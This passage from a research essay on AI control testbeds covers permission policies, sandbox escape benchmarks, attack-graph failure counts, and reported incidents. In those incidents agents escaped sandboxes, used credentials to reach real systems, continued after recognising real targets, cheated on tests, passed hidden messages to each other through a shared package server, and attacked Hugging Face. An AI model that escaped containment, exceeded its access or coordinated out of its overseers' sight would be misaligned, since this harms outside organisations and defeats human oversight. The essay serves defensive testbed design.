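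The grader wrongly passed 13 runs on one of the seven impossible tasks, which asks for the number of tokens (chunks of text) in a particular dataset. The agents submitted the exact expected number, which may have been in their training data, but the grader had no evidence that they had done the work. Impossible tasks are worth running occasionally because any success points to a fault in the grader or the policy.

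### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 agents, each combining a model with the software that connects it to its tools. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of the three policies, for a total of 9,612 scored runs. Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least (7.1 percentage points), but its costs rose the most (167.3%). Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most (18.3 points), and GPT-5.6 Luna's costs rose the least (16.0%).

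Part of the loss comes from the seven impossible tasks. On the other 82, success across all agents fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came when agents lost administrator rights, which lowered success to 66.9%. Additional limits on files, network and privileges lowered it by another 1.8 points. These results don't show that network limits have little effect, because the strictest level changes several things at once and the split might differ if the changes came in another order.

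The losses fell very unevenly across the tasks:

| Tasks | Success, open baseline | Success, strictest policy | Average cost compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 where the official solution still works | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 where the policy breaks the official solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The two groups had similar success rates without restrictions, so the second group wasn't simply harder. An official solution usually shows the conventional way to do a task. If it installs software for the whole machine or downloads a package from a site that isn't on the allowlist, many agents will try something similar and run into the same restriction. They then have to work around it, for example by building the software from source or finding substitute data. If the official solution doesn't need anything the policy restricts, most agents don't either.

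The team ran one agent on two tasks, 100 times each with the strictest policy and 100 times each without it, and read all 200 transcripts of the restricted runs. On one task, the typical cost nearly tripled under the policy while success stayed at 84%. On the other, the typical cost tripled and success fell from 90% to 29%. The team attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds.

Testbed builders can run the official solutions under a new policy to see in advance where it will cause problems. This takes little effort, but it isn't a perfect predictor, since some agents take a different route from the official one.

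Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. About 59% of the additional failures came from running out of time and 37% from finishing with a wrong solution. A testbed that reuses time limits set in an unrestricted environment may therefore exaggerate how much its security controls reduce usefulness. The builder should set the limits with the policy switched on.

Honest agents also run into restrictions often. About a third of the runs with complete records under the strictest policy (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections, although some of these were probably automatic retries by ordinary software. Refused requests can still be evidence of an attack, as in the billing example, but a monitor that raises an alarm at every refusal would flag a lot of honest work. Researchers need to know how many refusals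 honest runs produce before they set the alarm threshold.

### The limits of this evidence

All of these results come from one benchmark of command-line tasks, and every agent ran at high reasoning effort. The software around the model can also affect results more than the policy does. With no restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's coding tool and 34.5% with xAI's. The figures therefore apply to particular combinations of model and software, and developers of a testbed with a different setup should measure the losses in their own setup.

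The authors work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the study, so the paper is not an independent evaluation. They have released the code, which lets others check the results.

For control research, a more important limit is that Boundary-Bench doesn't measure security. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduce task completion, but didn't test whether they prevent harm. An agent that completes 65% of its tasks under the strictest policy might still be able to do a great deal of damage. To find out how much harm the restrictions prevent, researchers would have to add attack goals and a red team.

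### Choose tasks and goals that survive

BashArena reports that removing internet access cut task success only slightly, from 59% to 55%, but disabled three of the four attack goals and so removed most of the safety test. If such a simple restriction prevents so many harms, that is good news for a company, but the researchers now need other goals to test the protocol against.

With the old goals, the safety score would rise even if the monitor had not improved, because three of those goals had become impossible.

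Builders can avoid this by auditing attack goals the way Boundary-Bench audits tasks. The red team tries to reach each goal with the policy on and the monitor off. If it succeeds at least once, the goal is achievable and belongs in the test of the protocol. If it never succeeds, someone should find out why. The builder can list the goal as closed if the policy forbids a step that the goal requires. Otherwise, the red team may have missed a way to reach the goal, and calling it impossible would overstate what the policy prevents.

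Goals that follow UK AISI's design rule are the most likely to remain possible under tighter permissions, because they need only the access that honest work needs. Examples include writing the fix that quietly undercharges a customer and altering the test data so that a faulty fix appears to work. Goals that need an extra permission, such as contacting an outside computer, may become impossible under a tighter policy. It still makes sense to keep a few of these for configurations that allow them, because a testbed without any would miss harms that are possible in a looser workplace.

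The simplest way to choose main tasks would be to keep only those whose official solution works under the policy, like the 50 in Boundary-Bench. Usefulness scores would then be stable and easy to compare, but the selection would favor work that needs little access. Companies also want agents to install software, configure servers and repair broken systems. These jobs require more powerful permissions, which would let a model trying to cause harm do more damage. Leaving them out would understate both how much the restrictions limit useful work and how much harm the agent could do.

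If the policy blocks an important task, the builder can grant a narrow exception, as a company probably would, such as permission to write to one additional folder. Boundary-Bench allows no such exceptions, which is sensible in a benchmark that compares agents under a fixed policy. In a testbed that imitates a workplace, exceptions are part of the policy. The builder should decide on them and write them down before any attack runs, then check again which attack goals are possible, since an exception made for an honest task may also allow a goal that the policy had blocked.

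Real policies also contain mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the enforcement studies it reviewed all assume that someone trustworthy wrote the policy correctly. None examines policies that are too permissive by accident, or because an author short of time granted broad access to avoid the extra work of narrowing it. A testbed can measure the effect of such mistakes by running the same tasks and goals under the intended policy and under a copy with one plausible mistake, such as a credential that covers the customer records as well as the test database.

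## Modeling a sandbox that can fail

The permission policies described so far can contain mistakes, but the software behind them enforces them as written. A sandbox can also break, and an agent that escapes one has access that no policy gave it. A testbed that includes a sandbox has to model this failure without letting the agent actually escape.

### Two boundaries

A simulated boundary is a security control within the modeled workplace, and researchers treat its failure as a test result. The whole experiment runs inside an outer boundary that provides the real isolation, so a breach there is a security incident.

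In the billing example, suppose the agent works in a container, which separates programs from the rest of the machine. If the agent gets out and opens the simulated company's customer records, the attack has succeeded and the run counts. If it reaches the research team's own network, the team has to stop the experiment and find out what the agent touched.

If a testbed had only one boundary, every escape would be real, so researchers could never safely observe what an agent does next. They might also assume that the modeled company has isolation that exists only because the experiment is dangerous. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, which summarizes Anthropic's system card, describes a test that went further than planned. Staff had told an early version of the model to try to escape, and it reached outside systems it was not supposed to have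 access to, then posted details of what it had done on public websites.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that runs the agent in a container inside a hardened virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent's goal is to read a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that reads the file has broken the simulated boundary, the container, but is still inside the outer one, the virtual machine.

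A control testbed could use the same arrangement, with the simulated company's other systems in place of the file. It should keep separate records for the two boundaries. Once an agent starts attacking the outer boundary, the run is no longer a fair test of the workplace, and the researchers should investigate the run rather than score it.

### What each kind of isolation shares

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The type of isolation mostly affects the likelihood, which depends on how much the agent's environment shares with its host machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and what each program may do.

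| Isolation | Shares with the host | A failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The kernel and, unless permissions limit it, files and network | Whatever the account can reach; with a kernel flaw, the whole machine |
| Container | The kernel, though with a separate view of files, processes and network | The host and the other containers on it |
| Ordinary virtual machine | Hardware, and software that imitates a computer's many devices | The host and its other virtual machines |
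| Small virtual machine | Hardware, and a much smaller layer of such software | The same, but with fewer places to attack |
| Separate host | Perhaps a network, credentials and management tools | Whatever those connections reach |

According to slides from the 2013 Black Hat Europe security conference, a sandboxed process can still use nearly all of the operating system's functions, so it can escape through almost any kernel flaw. Containers also share the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues cite the British government's cybersecurity center, which says containers generally don't provide a strong boundary by themselves. It recommends, at a minimum, running the container inside a virtual machine.

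An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a security researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape the kind of virtual machine he would normally use. It escaped from the machine as it stood, again after a full update, and a third time after he rebuilt the virtualization software from its latest source code. This was only one researcher's setup, but prompt patching would not have prevented the escapes. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a small virtual machine designed to offer little to attack, but it did freeze the host, and the researcher says it might have escaped with more time. The Firecracker details come from a Trail of Bits passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier (2026), *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

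Companies don't always use the strongest option. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest providers typically use small virtual machines or similar isolation, while many open-source agents and developers' own tools rely on containers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two proprietary agent products that IBM's security testers examined in 2025. Both used poorly isolated containers. One container could reach cloud storage with copies of users' code, and the other had no limits on outgoing traffic and kept data between sessions. The developers had assumed that infrastructure built for ordinary applications was secure enough for agents. A realistic simulated sandbox may therefore have to be weaker than one a careful researcher would build.

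### The Inspect sandboxing toolkit

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of plugins for Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models. The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it. The sandbox therefore only has to contain the effects of those commands, and an agent that escapes has not gained access to its own weights. UK AISI acknowledges that an agent might in future try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

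One plugin runs small groups of containers and another runs larger, more complex environments. A third provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. An accompanying protocol classifies isolation along separate axes:

- tooling: which tools the model has, and whether it can run code;
- host: how well the sandbox protects the machine underneath;
- network: which outside systems the agent can contact.

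Testbed builders can use these axes to specify both the simulated boundary and the outer one. In the billing example, the simulated boundary might let the agent run any code in an ordinary container and contact one library server. The outer boundary might be a small virtual machine with no connection to anything outside the experiment. The "library server" would be another simulated machine inside that virtual machine.

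### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can get out of a container that has a known weakness. The researchers planted a different weakness in each of its 18 tasks. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs a container, and six the kernel. An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. A professional would need less than ten minutes for a task at level 1 and one to two hours for one at level 5.

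The agent can run commands in the container and usually has administrator rights there. It is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. Nobody monitors it. Marchand and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each task. They limited the original models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then tested four newer ones with a limit of 100 million.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
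|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100M | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100M | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
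| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.5M | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5M | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5M | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5M | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5M | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.5M | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

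These figures come from the paper's full results. Its text is inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.5. It also gives the model's overall rate as 49% and 56%, and claims the model had no success at level 5.

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which announced the benchmark, said that no model had solved the hardest tasks. About two months later, Marchand and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview "saturates" the benchmark, meaning it solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it.

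### What the rates can tell a testbed designer

The rates answer a narrower question than how likely an agent is to escape from a company's sandbox. Ignoring monitoring, that probability is roughly:

P(escape) = P(weakness present) × P(agent finds and uses it, given that it is present)

SandboxEscapeBench sets the first factor to 1 and measures the second. For capable models and easy weaknesses, the second is also close to 1, so the designer mainly needs to know how often a company's containers have such weaknesses, which the benchmark can't measure. If 5% of the containers have one, an agent like Mythos Preview could escape in about 5% of attacks by this route alone. The true probability could be higher, because the benchmark leaves out previously unknown flaws, or lower, because real defenders might notice the attempt and stop it.

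The difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. Every model that solved any task at level 5 did better there than at level 4, although level 4 has only two tasks. The intervals are also wide, so a model that succeeds in all five attempts at a task could have a true success rate as low as 57%. A designer who borrows a figure should use the result for the most similar weakness and test a range around it.

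A low rate can also mean that a model stopped trying. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failed runs it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, and nearly half of all its runs contained some refusal language. Treating GPT-5.2's 27% as the limit of its ability would therefore be risky.

An agent's success also depends on how much time and information it has. Among the original models, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, though the same hint barely helped GPT-5. An agent inside a company may get a similar hint by reading the code that configures its sandbox. Testbed designers should therefore specify how long the agent has, how many attempts it gets and what it can read.

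The benchmark counts a crashed sandbox as a failed escape, because a crash would attract attention and end the agent's work. A testbed should record crashes separately in its results, because a crash may be harmless in the billing example but would count as harm at a company where the attack goals include disrupting a service.

### Misconfiguration without a breakout

An agent can get out of a sandbox without breaking it if a connection has been left open by mistake. The line between this and breaking out is not perfectly sharp, since SandboxEscapeBench's easiest tasks also rely on bad settings. In those tasks, however, the agent has to use the setting to get past a boundary, while an open connection is already available. Using an open connection also leaves less evidence, because there is no refused request for a monitor to notice.

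Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes failures of this kind. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. The evaluation prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environments it was using.

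The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognizing that the target was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

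Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider review brought the total to four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations.

Anthropic later said it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is one company's review of its own systems, but it suggests that researchers should check an outer boundary's settings at least as carefully as its strength.

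Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check, before every evaluation, that the environment is sealed. It also wants prompts to contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, because a claim can be false. In a testbed, a false claim makes honest runs hard to interpret, because believing the prompt may lead an agent to do damage.

Another recommendation is to confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to complete it. Testbed builders should remember this when they deliberately run impossible tasks to check a grader or a policy. Anthropic has added a misconfigured challenge with no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests to see what models do when they get stuck.

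A boundary can also work as intended and still permit harm. Anthropic reports that UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests, and that the model took several unauthorized actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said that it had found no resulting real-world harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox. A testbed that recorded only escapes would have missed the unauthorized actions.

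In October, Anthropic reportedly restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The restrictions will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, an agency report in the Tribune. The decision followed cases outside cybersecurity testing, including a run in which a model submitted a police tip form with invented information.

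### Whether sandboxing is sufficient

After these incidents, people disagreed about whether the sandboxes had been badly built or no sandbox would have been enough. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, mostly tries to judge other people's arguments on this question. He starts with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and briefly mentions that Google had got its Gemini model to attack some websites.

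The best argument for sandboxing is that a good sandbox removes options whatever the agent intends. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, blames poor sandbox construction. It recommends a public taxonomy that scores a sandbox on seven layers, including the network, credentials and logging. Scores range from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). For example, an agent can't misuse a network connection if its machine has none. Firecracker's performance in the Trail of Bits test also shows that stronger isolation can help, and correct settings and timely updates would prevent most of the escapes in SandboxEscapeBench.

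Critics reply that useful agents need connections. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, points out that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, not what the agent may do there. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a problem that appears only with several agents. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and these changed what the recipients did. He warns that email and shared documents could carry such instructions between ordinary agents. Isolating each agent better would not solve this as long as they all need the shared service.

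Part of the disagreement is over what "sandbox" means. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* says isolation is not enough and calls for closed networks, credentials stored elsewhere and monitoring. The taxonomy in the TechRadar article already counts most of these as layers of the sandbox. The taxonomy's supporters and the critics would probably build similar systems. Even the TechRadar article says the taxonomy lacks a layer for what happens after containment fails, and that most of its product scores come from documentation, not hands-on tests.

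A small virtual machine with nothing valuable nearby may well be enough for now for a coding exercise that needs no network. The critics have the stronger argument when agents work inside an AI developer, because those agents have to use shared code, servers and credentials. A testbed for such agents should include the shared services, and its attack goals should include harms that an agent can cause without escaping the sandbox.

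### Three ways to represent a sandbox

The simplest choice is to make the simulated sandbox unbreakable, so that it blocks and logs every attempt to exceed its limits. This is reasonable when researchers want to compare two monitors on harms the agent can cause with its normal access, such as a billing fix that undercharges a customer. It also suits a simulated workplace where the off-limits resource is physically absent. The resulting safety score is valid only if the real sandbox is also unbreakable, and whoever publishes the score should state that condition.

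A sandbox that fails at a stated rate lets researchers study what happens after an escape without an agent that can carry one out. If the simulated escape succeeds, the testbed gives the agent the access it would have gained but keeps it within the outer boundary. The testbed should determine once per run whether the sandbox has a usable weakness. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an agent that tried 20 times would escape in 88% of runs, even though repeated attempts on a sound sandbox might achieve nothing.

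Researchers can get more information from the same number of runs by testing both states separately. If attacks cause harm in 4% of runs when the sandbox holds and 30% when it fails, a 5% failure rate gives:

P(harm) = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

A reader who thinks 5% is too optimistic can substitute another figure. This method is the best default for most control testbeds, because nobody knows the real failure rate very well. Its main drawback is that a simulated escape leaves out the commands a real attempt would involve, so the method can't measure whether a monitor would notice them.

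Measuring that requires a real container that the agent can attack, as in SandboxEscapeBench. This is the most expensive and dangerous option, but it is justified when researchers want to test the sandbox itself or a monitor's ability to detect escape attempts. Anthropic advises evaluators to conduct escape tests under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. For models that can break an ordinary virtual machine, the outer boundary should be stronger, such as a separate host with no connection to other systems. SandboxEscapeBench's original design gives the agent internet access, which teams reusing the benchmark should switch off unless a task depends on it.

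## How security controls change the possible attacks

A builder who audits attack goals learns which ones a policy leaves open. An attack graph can show what the audit doesn't, including which routes lead to those goals and how much would have to go wrong before a closed goal opened again.

An attack graph maps how an attacker could move through a system. Each node is a state of access, such as being able to run commands in the agent's workspace or send data to the internet. Each edge is a step from one state to another, and an attack path is a series of these steps. The policy permits some steps, while others are possible only if a control fails because of a software flaw, a wrong setting or a person's mistake.

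### Counting the failures an attack needs

To compare two setups, a builder can count the different controls that have to fail on each attack path, then take the lowest count:

fewest failures = minimum, over all paths to the goal, of the number of different controls that fail on the path

If the result is 0, the agent can reach the goal using only permitted steps. A control that must fail twice on the same path counts only once, because whatever defeated it the first time will probably work again.

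This count adapts k-zero-day safety, a measure that Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed for computer networks and later developed in *k-Zero Day Safety*. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that defenders don't know about. The measure, k, is the smallest number of different zero-day vulnerabilities an attacker would need to reach a particular asset.

In the later paper's opening example, an outsider wants control of the second of two machines on an internal network. Both run the same remote-login software, and a firewall blocks outsiders from contacting the second machine directly. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary scan would report the network as safe regardless of how the first machine is set up. If anyone can reach the first machine's login service, an attacker could use one unknown flaw in that software to take over the first machine and then the second,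 so k is 1. If the first machine accepts logins only from listed addresses, every attack path needs two different unknown flaws, so k is 2.

Wang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which nobody can measure how likely any flaw is, so they don't estimate it. They argue only that an attacker is less likely to have several usable flaws at once than to have one. Earlier researchers had measured security by the length of the shortest attack path or by the number of paths. The number of paths is still useful for breaking ties, since a goal that one failure can open in two ways is more exposed than a goal it can open in only one way.

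A control testbed needs a broader count than the k-zero-day measure, which covers unknown flaws in software that an attacker can reach over a network. The count used here also includes bad settings and reviewers who approve something harmful. The starting point differs too, and the agent should start with only the access its account gives it, because Wang and colleagues warn that assuming an insider on every machine makes every network look unsafe and the result useless.

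Calculating k exactly can take impractically long on a large network, though checking whether it reaches a fixed threshold is easier. A testbed with five components is small enough to work out by hand. The bigger problem is the original method's assumption that the attack graph is complete, which Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. If the builder forgets a path, the calculated k may be too high, and nothing in the result will reveal the mistake.

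### Four versions of one workplace

In a hypothetical example, an agent works on a company's code in its own workspace. The other components are a code repository that supplies the live program, a log store, the internet and, in some versions, a package server with copies of software libraries. The graph is meant to show which attacks remain for the monitor to catch, so it leaves out the monitor itself.

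- **Open:** The workspace can reach the internet. The agent can change the live code without review and edit the log of its own run.
- **Blocked internet:** A firewall stops all traffic from the workspace to the internet. Staff install the libraries in advance.
- **Shared package server:** The firewall stays, but all agents and the live program now get libraries from one server. The server can download new libraries from the internet, and it doesn't keep its users' activity apart.
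- **Review and protected logs:** The package server stays. A person must also approve every change to the live code, and only the security team can alter logs.

Nothing else connects to the internet, and the agent cannot edit the firewall's rules. Other agents can read the live code but not each other's workspaces, logs or proposed changes. Each cell gives the smallest number of failures that any path needs, then the number of paths that need only that many.

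| Attack goal | Open | Blocked internet | Shared package server | Review and protected logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send company data outside | 0 failures, 1 path | 1 failure, 1 path | 1 failure, 2 paths | 1 failure, 2 paths |
| Put harmful code in the live program | 0 failures, 1 path | 0 failures, 1 path | 0 failures, 1 path | 1 failure, 2 paths |
| Alter the log of the run | 0 failures, 1 path | 0 failures, 1 path | 0 failures, 1 path | 1 failure, 1 path |
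| Pass messages to another agent | 0 failures, 2 paths | 0 failures, 1 path | 0 failures, 2 paths | 0 failures, 1 path |

With the internet blocked, an attack needs one more failure to reach the first goal, but attacks on the code or the log are no harder. The package server then adds a second way to send data out. The agent is allowed to contact the server, and the server is allowed to contact the internet, so a flaw in the server could let the agent send data through it. An indirect route like this, through a permitted service that can reach what the agent cannot, is called a transitive path. The minimum number of failures needed is still 1, so a table would show the change only if it also included the number of paths.

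Code review has a similar gap, because the reviewer never sees the libraries. Harmful code can reach the live program if the reviewer misses it, or through an altered library if the package server fails. In every version, agents can leave each other messages without any control failing. The controls only change where agents can leave them, from the internet and the shared code to the package server.

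The graph also shows which improvements would be wasted. Suppose the company puts a second firewall around the whole group of machines and lets the package server through it. A direct connection from the workspace now requires two controls to fail, but the route through the server still requires only one, so the score for sending data outside stays at 1. The score rises to 2 if the company also cuts the server's internet connection and has staff load new libraries by hand, because both routes then require the second firewall and one other control to fail.

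Some additions weaken security. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an administrator adds a backup copy of an important server, and k for the data rises from 2 to 3, stays at 2 or falls to 1, depending on where the backup is placed in the network. In another, moving a machine behind a different firewall with the same access rules lowers k by one, because it creates a new connection to a neighboring machine. A builder should therefore recalculate the counts after every change, including changes meant to improve security.

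A path with a higher count can still be open more often. For example, a path that needs one failure with a 10% chance is open 10% of the time, while a path that needs two independent failures with a 40% chance each is open 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat all unknown flaws as equally likely and list this as a limitation. They also hadn't tested the measure against real attacks because they lacked suitable data. The counts are much more useful for finding paths that deserve an attack goal than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

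### When a bare testbed is cautious

One argument for leaving security controls out of a testbed is that doing so is cautious, because a protocol that works when the agent can do anything should work at least as well when the agent can do less.

That follows only if every attack path in the real workplace has a counterpart in the bare testbed that needs no more failures and is no easier for the monitor to detect. Direct attacks usually meet this condition. For example, sending data straight to the internet takes no failures in the open version above and one in the others, so the open version overstates the danger. Leaving out the firewall is therefore a cautious choice for goals of this kind.

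Attacks through a shared service cannot be tested in the open version because it has no package server. A red team cannot relay data through the server or alter a library on it, so the monitor's designers cannot learn what such an attack would look like. Attacks on shared credentials cannot be tested either, since a testbed that gives one agent free access to everything has no shared password for several agents to misuse.

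A control can also add attack paths that wouldn't exist without it. For example, a firewall adds one if the agent can change the file that lists permitted servers. If this file were in the code repository, the minimum number of failures needed to send data outside would fall from 1 to 0 in the two middle versions, which have no review. In the last version, a careless reviewer would become a third failure that is enough on its own to let the data out.

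Whether these omissions outweigh the exaggerated direct attacks depends on the numbers. In the earlier invented example, 60% of attacks would succeed in the bare testbed and the monitor missed 20% of those. Suppose that a different company's controls halve the share that would succeed to 30%, but that most of the remaining attacks go through a shared service, where the monitor misses half:

bare testbed: 60% × 20% = 12%

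workplace with shared services: 30% × 50% = 15%

The bare testbed would have reported 88% safety for a workplace where the true figure is 85%.

Honest agents often run into restrictions too, which can produce the same error as a blocked attack. An alarm threshold set in a testbed without security controls might therefore flag too much ordinary work. If the company raises the threshold to keep the number of audits manageable, more attacks will get through.

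Researchers using a bare testbed could tell the red team to ignore easy attacks and try only subtle ones. This works for code sabotage, because even a bare testbed has code to sabotage, but not for attacks on a service that the testbed lacks. The claim that a bare testbed is cautious therefore has to be checked separately for each attack goal, and the workplace's attack graph is a practical way to do that.

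### Attacks that look like work

In the last version of the workplace, harmful code can reach the live program through a proposed change or a library. Programmers doing honest work also propose changes and download libraries every day. Attacks were easier in the open version, but some of them used steps that a programmer would rarely need, such as editing a log.

Least privilege generally leaves only attacks that use access the task needs. A monitor can then no longer raise an alarm at every action of a certain kind, because that would stop the work. It has to assess what a change does, or whether the task accounts for an unusual request to the package server.

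Restrictions can also change what the agent tries. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a limit in their environment, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI was describing its own model and gave no rate for this behavior, but the report suggests that researchers should retest how agents respond when an action is refused whenever the model changes.

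### The package server in the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a path much like the one through the package server in the invented workplace. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

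Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network separately. The agents had no direct internet access. They got software libraries from Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI hosted itself so that containers wouldn't have to contact public sites. In some other research tasks, agents could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents were supposed to be fully isolated from one another.

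The package server was the transitive path to the public internet. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. The next day, an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that connection, but they did not cover the path through the package server, which the agent then used to get out.

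By the count used above, one failure was apparently enough for the agents to reach the internet. In OpenAI's timeline, the first internet access came before the first known sandbox breakout, so a stronger sandbox alone would probably not have prevented that access. Once they were online, the agents used passwords and access tokens that other people had exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production machines and copy four private code repositories.

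A second kind of path came from the package server credential, which many runs shared by design. From May, agents used it to leave messages for each other without exploiting a flaw. In late June, other agents used it to gain administrator access. OpenAI responded in early July by rebuilding the server, removing the shared credential from new runs and limiting the requests that agents could make.

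By July 8, agents were online and exchanging messages again. The repairs had closed particular paths but left the server between the agents and the internet, so one new flaw was enough to get agents back online. METR notes that even the minimal permissions needed to install libraries let agents leave messages, because the server was not explicitly designed to stop users from communicating. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

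The messages began in May, when a restriction kept an agent in a training run from reaching a file it needed. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a request on the server. ExploitGym later created similar pressure because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

### What earlier runs left behind

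The server also connected runs that took place at different times. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from a conference talk by OpenAI. A training run for a new, highly persistent model began on June 11, and its agents could read messages that earlier models had left.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material left on the server from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access, without repeating the attack that had produced it. In an attack graph, they started further along than the first agents. A testbed that begins every run from a clean state would not reproduce this.

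Security controls can themselves create risks. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, from a cloud service that stores credentials. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of this account of the network comes from OpenAI. METR studied how the agents behaved, mainly between July 7 and 13, and didn't try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell what the agents knew about the limits. Because the agents were in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, the incident is a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary coding agents would do the same. It is much better evidence that such a path can exist in a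 professionally designed environment.

### How OpenAI redesigned the isolation

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident had happened. The plan in its August report goes further:

- High-risk or untrusted code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox and one at the larger group of machines.
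- High-risk work may not have internet access, either directly or through another service. It may use a cached source of web content if it needs one.
- Supporting services need isolation, tighter limits or replacement, so that none offers a weaker route out.
- Neither the agents' workloads nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

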